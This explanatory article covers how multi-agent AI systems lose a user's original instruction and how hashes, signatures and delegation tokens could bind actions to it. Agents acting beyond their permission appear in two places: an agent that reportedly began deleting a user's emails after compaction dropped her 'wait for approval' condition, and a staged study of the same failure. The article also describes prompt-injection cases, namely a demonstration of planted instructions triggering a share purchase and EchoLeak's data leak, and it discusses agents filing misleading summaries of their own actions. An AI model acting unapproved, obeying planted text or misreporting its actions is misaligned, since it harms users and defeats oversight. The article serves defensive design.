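# Binding AI agents' actions to a person's original instruction when models rewrite it on the way

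## Why does the original instruction get lost in a chain of agents?

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks in open-ended settings, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents in roughly these terms and distinguishes them from older chatbots and conventional programs. A chatbot deals only with its user, whereas an agent acts on the world, usually by sending commands to other programs, called tools, such as a weather service, a booking site or a payment system. An agent can also work from an instruction that leaves things out, which a conventional program can't do because it needs complete input.

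An instruction often passes through more than one agent. The agent that receives it, the orchestrator, hands parts of the work to sub-agents, which may hand parts on again. Each handover is a hop. At most hops, a model rewrites the instruction for the next agent, for example as a paraphrase, a summary, a translation or a description of one subtask. When a tool charges a card, the text that triggered the charge may be several rewrites away from what the person typed, and the person has usually seen none of those rewrites.

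It is then hard to establish that the charge still matches the request. Security engineers have good methods for showing that a text has arrived unchanged, but here models change the text on purpose, and only what it asks for and permits has to stay the same.

Suppose a traveller writes this to an assistant:

> Book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for 12–14 May, at most €180 a night, and do not pay with the company card.

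Any of three texts might reach the agent that makes the booking.

- Text A: "Reserve a room at a hotel in Lyon for 12–14 May. Choose a refundable rate of €180 or less per night. Do not charge it to the company card."
- Text B: "Book a hotel room in Lyon for 12–14 May, maximum €180 a night."
- Text C: "Book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for 12–14 May, at most €1800 a night, and do not pay with the company card."

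Text A is a faithful rewrite because it asks for and permits the same things as the instruction. An agent could satisfy Text B, which reads like a fair summary, by booking a non-refundable room on the company card. Text C adds a single zero to the original, which allows ten times the price. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to whether a rewrite is faithful, since the text closest to the traveller's own words could also cost the most.

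### From one sentence to a tool call

The orchestrator in this example might give one sub-agent the hotel search and another the payment. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh conversation and gets only a prompt written by the parent agent. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Without a fork, the hotel sub-agent gets the traveller's sentence only if the orchestrator quotes it. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents, so even a sentence quoted at one level can be lost at the next.

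Developers split work this way so that each sub-agent can read a lot of material without crowding the others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that an orchestrator with sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. But Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave four models batches of factual look-ups and found no consistent improvement in accuracy from delegating them. The arrangement does seem to help with broad research tasks, though, and it is unlikely to go away.

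It is harder to decide what the orchestrator should put in the new prompt. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, require every sub-agent prompt to be self-contained. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces an agent prompt that instructs the orchestrator to "narrow the delegated ask to the concrete output you need next". These rules come from different systems and each is sensible, but a model following both has to judge which of the traveller's conditions the next agent needs. Very short prompts worked badly at Anthropic. When the lead agent passed on little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The company then had the lead agent state an objective, an output format, the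 tools and sources to use and the limits of the task. This improves delegation but adds more text that the person did not write. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent system, warns that correct specification of the task depends on the orchestrator's wording and not on a typed contract, a fixed form with defined fields.

Splitting an instruction into subtasks also makes it harder to define a faithful rewrite, because no single subtask covers the whole instruction. A sub-agent that can only search for hotels doesn't need the card ban, so its prompt can safely omit it, but the omission matters a great deal in the prompt for the agent that pays. Whether text B can safely leave out the ban depends on which agent receives it and what tools that agent has, so someone has to check the subtasks as a set.

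The second pressure is the need to save context. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the software commonly asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the hotel search runs through dozens of pages of offers, compaction may produce a summary like text B. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for a requirement whose removal leaves the main goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable. "Refundable" and the card ban are both side constraints, because without them the goal is still to book a room in Lyon.

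Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that such conditions go first because a summarising model keeps what is necessary to continue the task, and side constraints are necessary only to continue it correctly. This hypothesis fits their sample of 44 real coding sessions, where summaries dropped 36.8% of the user's statements about what not to do or touch and 6.2% of the statements about what to build. In their benchmark runs, models lost constraints even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep them.

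The original instruction may get lost more because models rewrite the text than because they shorten it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bases this conclusion on two findings: copying constraints out in a separate pass saved most of them, and replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising on a set of coding tasks. The second finding is weaker support than it looks because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods in that coding study left the original task prompt in place, so neither could have lost a rule stated there. The coding study does show that an agent can discard a good deal of text without touching the instruction.

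Models also add details when they rewrite an instruction. The traveller gave no year, number of guests or preferred district, and somebody has to supply at least the first two. A model usually guesses right, which is why people tolerate instructions this short, but it can guess wrong. In one test by Stojanovska and colleagues, the user asked for the release years of books, and orchestrators often added the medium or the author before passing the question on. When GPT-5 had to delegate, 93% of the media it added were correct for books from before its training cutoff, but only 6% were correct for books published in 2026. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told the sub-agent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The sub-agent answered 2015, which is correct for the song but not for the novel.

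A later agent does not necessarily repair such an error. When the question was about another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, the orchestrator asked the sub-agent about a film instead. The sub-agent saw evidence of the book three times in its search results and still answered 1913. These were factual look-ups with no money at stake, so the rates are weak evidence about hotel bookings. But a sub-agent that follows an incorrect prompt could easily get a booking wrong in the same way.

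At the end of the chain, the instruction is turned into a tool's parameters, which are named fields with values of a set type. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for a mine's control room that breaks a dispatcher's question into subtasks and decides what to call by reading each specialist agent's JSON schema, a formal list of the fields it accepts. A hotel tool might want a city, an arrival date, a departure date, a number of guests and a payment method. "12–14 May" splits into two dates. "Refundable" survives if there is a field for it; otherwise an agent has to apply it earlier, when choosing among the offers. A payment tool typically has a field for the card to charge but none for a card to avoid, so an agent has to follow the card ban by choosing a different card, which it can do reliably only if it still knows about the ban.

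The result passes back through the same chain. Anthropic's documentation warns that the parent agent may summarise a sub-agent's report in its own reply. The traveller may therefore read "Your Lyon hotel is booked, €165 a night" and have no reason to suspect that the room is non-refundable.

### Hashes, signatures and planted text

Most proposals for protecting the instruction draw on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short output of fixed length, called its digest. A common choice, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, and with a sound function nobody has a practical way to find a different text that shares it. Changing even one character produces a digest that looks unrelated, so the digests of texts A and C are no closer to the instruction's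 digest than that of an unrelated text would be. If the traveller's device records the instruction's digest at the start, the digest can serve as a commitment, which fixes the text so that nobody can later pass off another as the original, provided that all parties hash the same bytes (a canonical form).

Unlike a digest alone, a digital signature shows who wrote a text. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software uses the private key to compute a signature for one particular text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If the text changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these words. It does not hide the words or show that they are true, wise or faithful to some earlier text. It also matters whose key it is. If the orchestrator signs text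 B, the signature is valid but proves only that the orchestrator endorses text B.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that an agent will process, such as a web page, an email or another agent's reply, and the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack is possible because the user's request and the material both reach the model as text, with no dependable barrier between them. In the Lyon case, a hotel's description might contain a passage written for booking agents rather than guests. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an undated editor's draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, compares prompt injection to the older "confused deputy" problem. In that problem, an outsider tricks a program into using authority it legitimately holds for the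 outsider's ends.

### Five troubles with different remedies

The wording of a bad rewrite does not reveal its cause. Text B may come from a clumsy summary or a hijacked agent, and text C could come from a model's copying error. The cause matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Sometimes a model loses a condition even though nobody has tampered with it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. Fortune (2026) quoted her description of the agent rushing to delete her mail. The AI Incident Database's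 *Incident 1542* is more cautious, stating that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete it, and the explanation is Yue's own. Wang and colleagues have since staged a similar case, in which an agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. Signatures do little to prevent this, since an orchestrator that nobody has tampered with will still sign its own defective summary. A remedy has to keep the original condition available or detect that it is missing.

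A compromised agent alters the task deliberately. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news and received a summary containing hidden instructions. The assistant then bought ten shares, and the user saw only the news. The case is a proof of concept, and Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity products for agents. Microsoft's AI Red Team named "Inter-Agent Trust Escalation" as a type of failure in June 2026, after a year of test attacks on deployed systems. CYFIRMA's *THE TRUST CASCADE* notes that this does not establish a confirmed real-world campaign. Cryptography can do more against this kind of alteration. If the traveller signed the instruction and the booking service can see it, a compromised agent cannot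 pass off text C as the traveller's words. It can still present text C as its own paraphrase, so the service also needs a reason to insist on the original.

An agent can mistake outside text for an instruction and act on it, even when the traveller's sentence is unchanged, the signature is valid and all the agents are sound. The demonstration above used this technique with a malicious agent as the source, but an attacker may not need an agent. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. As Kolhe recounts, hidden text in an email could make the assistant leak company data without the user clicking on anything. Checking the integrity of the original instruction doesn't help much against such attacks, because the instruction is intact, but limiting what the agent may do, whatever it has read, can help.

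A party may also deny afterwards what it asked for or did. The traveller disputes a bill of €1800 a night, and the assistant's operator replies that €1800 is what the traveller typed. Either could be lying, and neither side will trust a log that the other keeps and can edit. Chan and colleagues propose binding an agent to the legal identity of a person or company, partly as evidence that the agent entered into a contract on that party's behalf, but identity alone doesn't establish what the party requested. Bucci and colleagues observe that the record of what someone authorised and the record of what an agent did tend to be kept in separate systems with no cryptographic link between them. They mention one deployment where an attacker could attach a different request to a valid permission because the two were signed separately, a flaw that was fixed by using a single signature for both.

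The fifth problem is misinterpretation, which can happen without any loss, attacker or dispute. Bucci and colleagues sort failures of delegated authority into five categories. Four concern authority that a system does not properly bound, attest, enforce or authenticate. The last is authority "not properly interpreted", where the right person gives a valid instruction and the agent carries it out, but the result is not what the person meant. Their example is someone who asks a friend to fetch milk and gets the wrong kind. People usually resolve this with a question or a quick complaint, but an agent with no way to ask carries on. Bucci and colleagues also argue that intent loses fidelity at each hop because agents pass permissions down the chain without the context that gave them meaning. They base this argument on the structure of such systems and offer no measurements.

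The Lyon instruction could be misread in this way. A booking tool will probably take "12–14 May" to mean two nights, with arrival on the 12th and departure on the 14th. A traveller whose last meeting ends late on the 14th may have meant three. Every agent in the chain could pass on the exact sentence, with a valid signature, and that traveller would still have no room on the last night. Somebody has to ask the traveller, or show them the dates, before the booking goes through.

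## What does a digest of an instruction prove?

A digest can prove what the traveller typed, even months later and between parties who distrust each other, as long as somebody recorded the digest in time and kept the text. The digest serves as a commitment, which the traveller opens by revealing the text so that anyone can check that it matches the digest. This doesn't establish whether the traveller meant two nights or three by "12–14 May".

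A commitment is binding if the party that made it cannot open it to two different texts. It is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the text from the commitment alone. A plain digest is binding but, as shown below, often not hiding. Binding is enough for some purposes. The lecture slides *Commitment Schemes* (2010) describe a server that keeps only the digest of some data while possibly malicious clients store the data. When a client returns the data, the server hashes it and compares the result with its digest. A booking service could do the same with the Lyon instruction, keeping the digest while the agents pass along the sentence.

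### Substituting another text

How hard it is to cheat depends on who chose the text. Suppose a compromised sub-agent receives the traveller's sentence and wants to replace it with another that has the same digest. Someone else chose the original sentence, so the sub-agent has to match a digest that is already fixed, and second-preimage resistance makes that infeasible.

An author who chooses both texts has more freedom than someone who must match an existing digest. A traveller who plans to dispute a bill could write two instructions, one with a limit of €180 and one with €1800, and vary the wording of both until their digests match. The traveller would send the €1800 version and later claim to have sent the other. Preventing this requires collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same digest. An assistant's operator could do the same if the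 assistant drafts a confirmation for the traveller to sign, because the operator then chooses the words.

NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute, lists the strength of SHA-256 as 128 bits against collisions and 256 − L(M) bits against second preimages. A strength of n bits means that an attack takes roughly 2ⁿ evaluations of the function. L(M) is a small deduction for long messages, equal to log₂(len(M)/512), where len(M) is the message's length in bits. The Lyon sentence is 920 bits long in the usual encoding, so the deduction is about 0.85, and the sub-agent would need about 2²⁵⁵ evaluations to find a different message with the same digest.

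Collisions take less work to find because each new text can match any earlier one. A collection of 2¹²⁸ texts contains about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, each of which matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so there is a realistic chance of a match at about that size. Hashing that many texts, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, would still take around 10²² years at a billion a second.

A hash function can resist second preimages much better than it resists collisions, as the older function SHA-1 does. NIST rates SHA-1 below 80 bits against collisions but at 160 − L(M) bits against second preimages, and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. SHA-1 might still stop a sub-agent from replacing someone else's sentence, but it gives much weaker protection against an author who prepares two sentences with the same digest. A booking service can't know in advance which attack it will face, so it should require a function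 that resists both.

### Guessing the text from the digest

Suppose a company's payment assistant hashes instructions of the form "Pay €[amount] to [payee]" and writes the digests to a log that outsiders can read. An outsider who can list 10,000 likely payees and 10,000 likely amounts has 10⁸ candidate sentences. Hashing them all takes a tenth of a second at an assumed 10⁹ hashes a second, and a match with the log reveals the payee and the amount.

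This attack works without breaking SHA-256. Preimage resistance should prevent anyone from recovering a text from its digest, but NIST defines it for a randomly chosen hash value. The digest of one of 10⁸ known sentences is not random in that sense.

A digest can also reveal the traveller's price limit. If a hotel receives the digest with a request for a quote and can guess everything in the instruction except the limit, it can test every whole-euro limit up to €1000 with a thousand hashes. It would then know that the traveller will pay €180 and would have little reason to offer the room for €150. Free wording is harder to guess than a fixed template, but relying on that would be unwise because a language model can generate many likely phrasings.

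The usual repair is to hash a random value together with the text:

`c = H(r || m)`

Here m is the instruction, r is a random string of fixed length, such as 256 bits, and r || m means r followed by m. To open the commitment, the traveller's device reveals r and m, and the checker computes H(r || m) and compares it with c. Until then, an attacker has to guess both r and m.

OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* describes the same fix for SD-JWT, a standard for signed credentials whose holder can reveal some fields and withhold others. Without a random value, anyone could find a hidden age between 18 and 100 by hashing all 83 possibilities. The guide calls for at least 128 unpredictable bits, fresh for every field. If r is reused, a party that learns it from one opening can test guesses against every other commitment made with it.

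The fixed length matters for binding. If r could have any length, a dishonest committer could claim that r also included everything in the Lyon sentence up to and including "and do not", which would leave "pay with the company card" as the instruction. The joined string, and therefore c, would be the same.

Collision resistance alone does not guarantee hiding, because a function can resist collisions and still copy part of its input into its output. The standard argument that H(r || m) hides m therefore treats the hash function as if it returned a fresh random value for each new input. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (Halevi and Micali) gives a different construction that needs only collision resistance. SHA-256 has no known leak of this kind, so H(r || m) seems adequate for instructions.

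In practice, keeping r safe is probably more important, because a device that loses r can't open its own commitment. The commitment hides the sentence only from parties that have not received the opening, such as readers of a public log, so a booking service that checks the original will see it.

### Agreeing on the bytes

A hash function works on bytes, so the digest of an instruction depends on how its characters are encoded. The Lyon sentence has 111 characters, including an en dash and a euro sign. It occupies 115 bytes in UTF-8, the most common encoding today, 111 in the older Windows-1252 and 222 in UTF-16. The three versions look identical on screen but have different digests, so a canonical form has to name one encoding.

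Even within one encoding, the same visible text can be stored as different bytes. The "ô" in "Hôtel" may be a single character or a plain "o" followed by a combining accent. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, defines normal forms to remove such differences, and Normalization Form C (NFC) generally uses the single character. But NFC does not change an en dash to a hyphen, change a non-breaking space to an ordinary one, or delete a stray line break at the end. The parties need a rule for each of these, unless they keep the text exactly as typed and pass along those bytes.

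Removing more variation would stop more harmless edits from causing mismatches, but it can quickly become dangerous. A rule that deletes punctuation would turn both "€180.00" and "€18,000" into "€18000", so the two limits would share a digest.

Structured records add the problem of field order. In JSON, a common text format for records, a price limit and a currency can appear in either order without changing the meaning, but the bytes differ. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, sorts the fields, removes white space between them and writes numbers in one standard way, so that 180 and 180.0 come out the same. It does not change the characters inside each value, so a system that needs NFC has to apply it separately.

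Deciding what to include is harder. If the traveller attaches a company travel policy and writes "stay within the attached rules", a digest of that sentence does not cover the rules themselves, so the record should also contain a digest of the attached file. A link is not enough, because somebody could change the page after the traveller has signed.

Earlier turns of the conversation matter for the same reason. Suppose the assistant finds a room at €165, mentions that the rate is non-refundable and asks whether to go ahead. The traveller replies, "Yes, do it." Those words have the same digest in every conversation, so the commitment is useful as evidence only if it also covers the offer the traveller accepted, and probably the original request too.

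One way to do this is to chain the turns. The software hashes the first turn to get t₁, then computes t₂ = H(t₁ || turn 2), and so on, with each turn stored in canonical form and labelled with its speaker. The last value commits to the whole conversation in order. Checking it later requires the full transcript, which an agent discards when it compacts its context, so the transcript must be stored outside the model's working context. It must also contain the assistant's turns as the traveller saw them, because a log of what the model generated could differ from what the app displayed.

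### Signer, time, session and expiry

Anyone can compute a digest, so a compromised orchestrator could hash text C and call the result the traveller's commitment. The booking service therefore needs a signature over the commitment, made with a key it knows is the traveller's. The signed record should also name the signer. Otherwise another party could remove the signature, sign the same commitment with its own key and present the request as its own.

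A signature on the sentence alone doesn't cover when and where the instruction applies. The Lyon instruction gives no year, so without an expiry date an agent could present it again the following spring, when a request for 12–14 May would again look reasonable. An expiry date prevents this but does not stop someone from copying the signed instruction into a second session on the same day and booking a second room. To prevent that, the record needs a session identifier or a single-use number, and the service has to store the numbers it has already accepted.

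The time of signing helps establish the order of events, for example whether the traveller lowered the limit before or after the booking. A device's own clock is weak evidence because its owner can set it. An independent time-stamping service can sign the commitment together with the time of receipt, which shows that the commitment existed by then.

One signature needs to cover all of these details. Otherwise an attacker could combine parts of different records, as in the deployment that Bucci and colleagues mention.

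### Texts A, B and C against the digest

Let d₀ be the digest of the traveller's sentence in an agreed canonical form, and let d_A, d_B and d_C be the digests of the three texts that might reach the booking agent.

| Text received | Faithful to the instruction? | Digest | Equal to d₀? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's own sentence | Yes, it is identical | d₀ | Yes |
| Text A | Yes, in other words | d_A | No |
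| Text B | No, it omits "refundable" and the card ban | d_B | No |
| Text C | No, it allows ten times the price | d_C | No |

The number of differing bits doesn't show how close a text is to the original, since each of the three digests will differ from d₀ in about 128 of its 256 bits, as an unrelated text's digest would. Adding the random value r doesn't change this, since the checker still learns only whether the revealed text is the committed one.

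A booking service could therefore follow two simple policies, and neither works well. If it refuses every text that fails the check, it refuses text A along with the other two, and it will refuse nearly everything because most hops involve a rewrite. If it accepts a mismatch whenever an agent describes the text as a paraphrase, it will accept text C.

The digest becomes useful again if the service also receives the original sentence, perhaps inside a delegation token. The service can then confirm that it has the traveller's exact words, but it still needs another way to compare them with the text it is about to act on. Some researchers have looked for digests that would still match after a paraphrase, which ordinary hash functions are designed to prevent.

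### The Delegation Receipt Protocol

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) combines many of these parts into one design. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It has no standing as a standard. Nelson, the only author, works at Authproof, which offers a hosted service based on the protocol. Nelson posted the first version on 26 April 2026. The latest, numbered 10, dates from 13 June and expires on 15 December.

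The protocol involves a user, an agent and the operator that builds and runs the agent. Before the agent starts, the operator shows the user the instructions it intends to give the agent, along with lists of permitted actions and prohibitions, and a time window. The user reviews these and signs a record of them, called a delegation receipt, which contains a SHA-256 hash of the operator's instructions. The operator's software then submits the receipt to an append-only log, and the agent may not act until the log has confirmed the entry.

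The log is meant to stop anyone from changing past entries. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an independent time stamp and a sequence number. If someone alters or removes an entry in the middle, the hash stored in the next one no longer matches. In a May version, Nelson claimed that this made it impossible to insert or delete records undetected. Nelson qualified this claim in version 10. An operator can still cut off the end of the log, because no later entry holds a hash of the missing part, or keep two consistent logs and show each party a different one. Nelson now recommends that operators register summaries of their logs with an independently monitored service.

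Before each action, the agent runs up to 15 checks, including whether the user has revoked the receipt, whether the signature is valid, whether the action is on the permitted list and whether the hash of the operator's current instructions still matches the one the user signed.

This last check guards against an operator that changes its standing instructions after the user has agreed to them. It does not protect the user's own words. For the Lyon booking, the operator's instructions might read "Find and book hotels that meet the customer's request." The traveller reviews that text and signs its hash. The receipt has no field for the traveller's sentence about Lyon, so if the orchestrator turned that sentence into text B or text C, the operator's instructions would remain the same and the check would pass.

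The check also seems unlikely to catch a determined operator. Nelson writes that any deviation from the committed instructions is provable from the public log. But the log holds the hash of what the operator promised, and the operator runs the software that does the comparison. A dishonest operator could give the promised text to the checker and something else to the model. Nelson partly concedes this, since the draft also calls for attested hardware and operating-system controls to stop a compromised agent from ignoring the result. The existing prototype, an alpha version, simulates the hardware in software.

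Some of the traveller's conditions could survive in the structured fields. If the traveller's software listed use of the company card as a denied action, the ban would still apply even if the sub-agent's prompt were text B, because an orchestrator that issues a narrower receipt to a sub-agent must carry every denied action forward. The price limit is less secure because the format has an optional place for constraints on an action's arguments, but none of the 15 checks specifies how to test them. Nelson bars natural language from the list of permitted actions because a phrase like "manage email" does not specify a definite set of operations. Nelson also acknowledges that a "semantic gap" remains between what a user authorises and what the user intends.

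The draft also illustrates several of the difficulties described above.

- It specifies UTF-8, NFC and sorted fields, yet its rules for computing the receipt's identifier are circular if read literally, because one of the hashed fields itself contains the identifier. Two programmers could resolve this differently and get different digests.
- It lets an operator keep confidential instructions out of the log and publish only their hash, without a random value. That protects a long, unusual prompt reasonably well. The draft's own example, "Summarize unread emails and add meeting summaries to calendar", would be much easier to guess.
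- It checks the signature against the public key inside the receipt, so the verifier still needs another source for whose key it is.
- It blocks a repeated receipt only within one session. If someone reuses the receipt in another session before it expires, an auditor may notice this in the log afterwards, by which time the second room may be booked.

A developer could extend the protocol to cover the traveller's sentence by having the traveller's device put c = H(r || m) in the receipt's optional free-form metadata section, which the user's signature covers. In the dispute over €1800 a night, the traveller could then reveal r and the sentence to show which limit the sentence had set when the receipt was signed. The agent would still ignore c when booking, because Nelson requires verifiers to ignore metadata they do not recognise.

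## How can the signed instruction travel with the task?

A system can let models rewrite a task freely if the original sentence travels with it. The orchestrator writes whatever prompt the hotel agent needs, such as text B, and attaches a delegation token, which is a signed record of who authorised what and includes the traveller's sentence. The signature covers only the original, so paraphrasing does not invalidate it, but somebody still has to compare the two texts.

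Engineers proposed at least three such token formats in 2025 and 2026. All three use the word "intent", but the signature covers quite different things in each, and one has no place for the user's words.

### A token for the Lyon booking

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, or HDP, comes closest to the idea. Dalugoda (2026) presented it in March in *HDP*. Dalugoda works at Helixar, a New Zealand company that publishes software for the protocol. HDP is also an individual Internet-Draft, with no more standing than Nelson's. The newest version, 03, is *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), dated 6 October.

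An HDP token starts with the issuer, the person or system that signs on the user's behalf. After two hops, a token for the Lyon booking might look like this, with invented identifiers and shortened signatures:

```json
{
  "hdp": "0.1",
  "header": {
    "token_id": "7d0c2a4e-5b1f-4c3a-9e68-2f4b8d1a6c35",
    "issued_at": 1803895200000,
    "expires_at": 1803981600000,
    "session_id": "lyon-trip-01",
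    "version": "0.1"
  },
  "principal": { "id": "traveller-17", "id_type": "opaque" },
  "scope": {
    "intent": "Book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for 12–14 May, at most €180 a night, and do not pay with the company card.",
    "authorized_tools": ["hotel_search", "hotel_booking"],
    "authorized_resources": ["https://hotels.example"],
    "data_classification": "confidential",
    "network_egress": true,
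    "persistence": true
  },
  "chain": [
    { "seq": 1, "agent_id": "orchestrator-1",
      "agent_type": "orchestrator", "timestamp": 1803895260000,
      "action_summary": "Pass the hotel booking to the hotel agent.",
      "parent_hop": 0, "hop_signature": "s1..." },
    { "seq": 2, "agent_id": "hotel-agent-1",
      "agent_type": "sub-agent", "timestamp": 1803895320000,
      "action_summary": "Book a hotel room in Lyon for 12–14 May, maximum €180 a night.",
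      "parent_hop": 1, "hop_signature": "s2..." }
  ],
  "signature": { "kid": "issuer-key-1", "alg": "Ed25519", "value": "s0..." }
}
```

The header contains the record's number, session and period of validity, with times in milliseconds since 1970. The `principal` is the traveller, identified here by a string that means nothing to outsiders. The `scope` is what the traveller authorised. Its `intent` field is free text, and Dalugoda asks issuers to use the person's own words there "where practical". The other scope fields are coarse and cover tools, resources, the sensitivity of the data, network access and whether the agent may store anything. None of them can hold a price limit, a refund condition or a forbidden card, so in this token those conditions appear only in the `intent` text.

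Each agent that handles the task adds a hop record with a short `action_summary` of how it interpreted the task. The hotel agent's summary here is text B. An auditor who compares it with `intent` can see that "refundable" and the card ban were missing by the second hop. The first summary is too vague to show whether the orchestrator or the hotel agent dropped them.

### How the signatures fit together

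The issuer signs the token before any agent has touched it, while the chain is still empty. Let k be the issuer's secret key, J(x) the canonical form of a record x under RFC 8785, and h₁ and h₂ the two hop records without their signatures. The three signatures are then:

`s₀ = Sign(k, J(token without its signature, chain = []))`

`s₁ = Sign(k, J([s₀, h₁]))`

`s₂ = Sign(k, J([s₀, h₁ with s₁, h₂]))`

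The root signature s₀ covers the header, the traveller and the scope, including the Lyon sentence. Each hop signature covers s₀, every earlier hop and the new hop, so nobody without k can alter an early hop and keep the later signatures valid.

The first version of Helixar's draft, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), has seven verification steps, and the verifier rejects the token at the first step that fails.

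1. The verifier recognises the version.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The root signature is valid under the issuer's public key.
4. The hop numbers start at 1 and have no gaps.
5. Every hop has a valid signature.
6. The chain is no longer than `max_hops`, if the issuer set that limit.
7. The session identifier matches the verifier's current session.

None of this requires a network connection. Dalugoda puts the whole check at under two milliseconds for a typical ten-hop chain and the token at roughly 4 to 8 kilobytes, so time and token size are unlikely to be the obstacle.

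The third step had a mistake. Helixar told verifiers to remove the signature field and check the signature against what remained, but the Lyon token now contains two hops added after the issuer signed. A verifier that followed the text exactly would have rejected every token with a hop in its chain. Dalugoda corrected this in version 01, dated 3 August, where the verifier first resets the chain to empty.

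With that correction, the checks catch some changes to the Lyon token and miss others:

| What someone does | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes €180 to €1800 in `intent` | Root signature fails |
| Edits the orchestrator's summary | Hop signatures fail |
| Removes the first hop | Hop numbering fails |
| Removes the second hop | Token passes |
| Submits a false summary for signing | Token passes |

### From gatekeeper to record

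Dalugoda's March design required agents that execute tools to verify the complete chain before acting. Version 03 instead forbids services from using an HDP token, its contents or the result of verifying it to decide whether, or on what conditions, to allow an action. A missing or broken token is a finding for an auditor, and the booking goes ahead under the hotel's existing access rules.

Dalugoda credits the change to Alan Karp, who reviewed the drafts. Karp objected that any check that can deny an action is an access control mechanism, whatever its designer calls it. Adding one to a system that already has its own gives attackers another target, and the existing system may treat the new check's refusals as faults. Karp and Dalugoda had been discussing this for months. On a W3C mailing list in April, Dalugoda (2026) agreed that HDP should focus on audit and leave delegation to others.

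Version 03 drops the expiry and session checks, leaving five verification steps. Both fields stay in the token as information for the auditor. An old token proves the same thing years later, which is useful in a dispute over a bill. But HDP no longer protects against an agent reusing the Lyon instruction to book a second room, so another mechanism has to prevent that. When version 03 appeared, the published software still followed version 02, including the checks before an action.

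The new rule also limits what developers can build on HDP. A booking service that wanted to compare the traveller's sentence with text B, and refuse to book on a mismatch, would need to get the signed sentence from somewhere other than the HDP token. Keeping access decisions in one place seems sound, but it means HDP can help explain a bad booking but can't prevent it, so something outside the protocol has to enforce the scope.

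### What a hop record can prove

In version 0.1 of the token format, which all four drafts share, the issuer's key signs every hop. To add a record, an agent sends it to the issuer, which signs it and returns the longer token. The signature s₂ therefore shows that the issuer recorded a hop in the hotel agent's name, but not that the hotel agent wrote that hop or knew about it. If the issuer does not check who is calling, a compromised orchestrator could submit a summary as if it were the hotel agent.

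The arrangement also requires the issuer to be reachable at every hop. If the traveller's phone is the issuer, s₀ is good evidence of what the traveller typed, but the phone has to stay online and countersign the work of agents it has no information about. If the assistant's operator is the issuer, signing is easy, but s₀ proves only what the operator recorded. An operator that wrote €1800 into `intent` could produce a valid token to support its side of the dispute.

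Dalugoda plans to let agents sign their own hops in a later version, with a fresh key for each delegation, but to keep issuer signing as the default because developers have struggled with client signing before. OAuth 1.0, an early standard for granting apps access to accounts, required every client to sign its requests, which developers found so hard to get right that OAuth 2.0 dropped the requirement. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents stronger keys, held in hardware, and keeping records that link each action to both the agent's credential and the person who authorised it.

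Better keys would not make the summaries true. A model may have written the `action_summary`, and the hotel agent could submit text A as its summary while acting on text B. Dalugoda conceded in March that the protocol cannot detect a genuine hop with a misleading summary, for example after a prompt injection. Version 03 recommends that, where possible, a component outside the agent's control write the record, such as a gateway with access to the agent's tool calls. A gateway could report the price and the card accurately, but it would have more trouble reporting how the agent understood its task, which is what the summary is for. Logging the full text of every rewrite would give the auditor more information than a summary does.

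The chain can also be cut short, as Nelson's log can. The orchestrator could remove the second hop and present the shorter token, which would still verify. Dalugoda suggests comparing the last agent in the chain with the agent that presented the token. This catches a stranger with an old copy, but not the orchestrator, whose own hop is now the last. It would help if the booking service kept a signed receipt with the digest of the token it saw.

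An agent can also pass on a task without adding a hop, and the token won't show it. The `max_hops` limit leaves a similar gap by design. If the issuer sets it to two and the hotel agent hands the payment to a third agent, the record ends before anyone chooses a card. Dalugoda would hold the last recorded agent responsible for everything that follows. That may settle who is to blame without showing how the card ban was lost.

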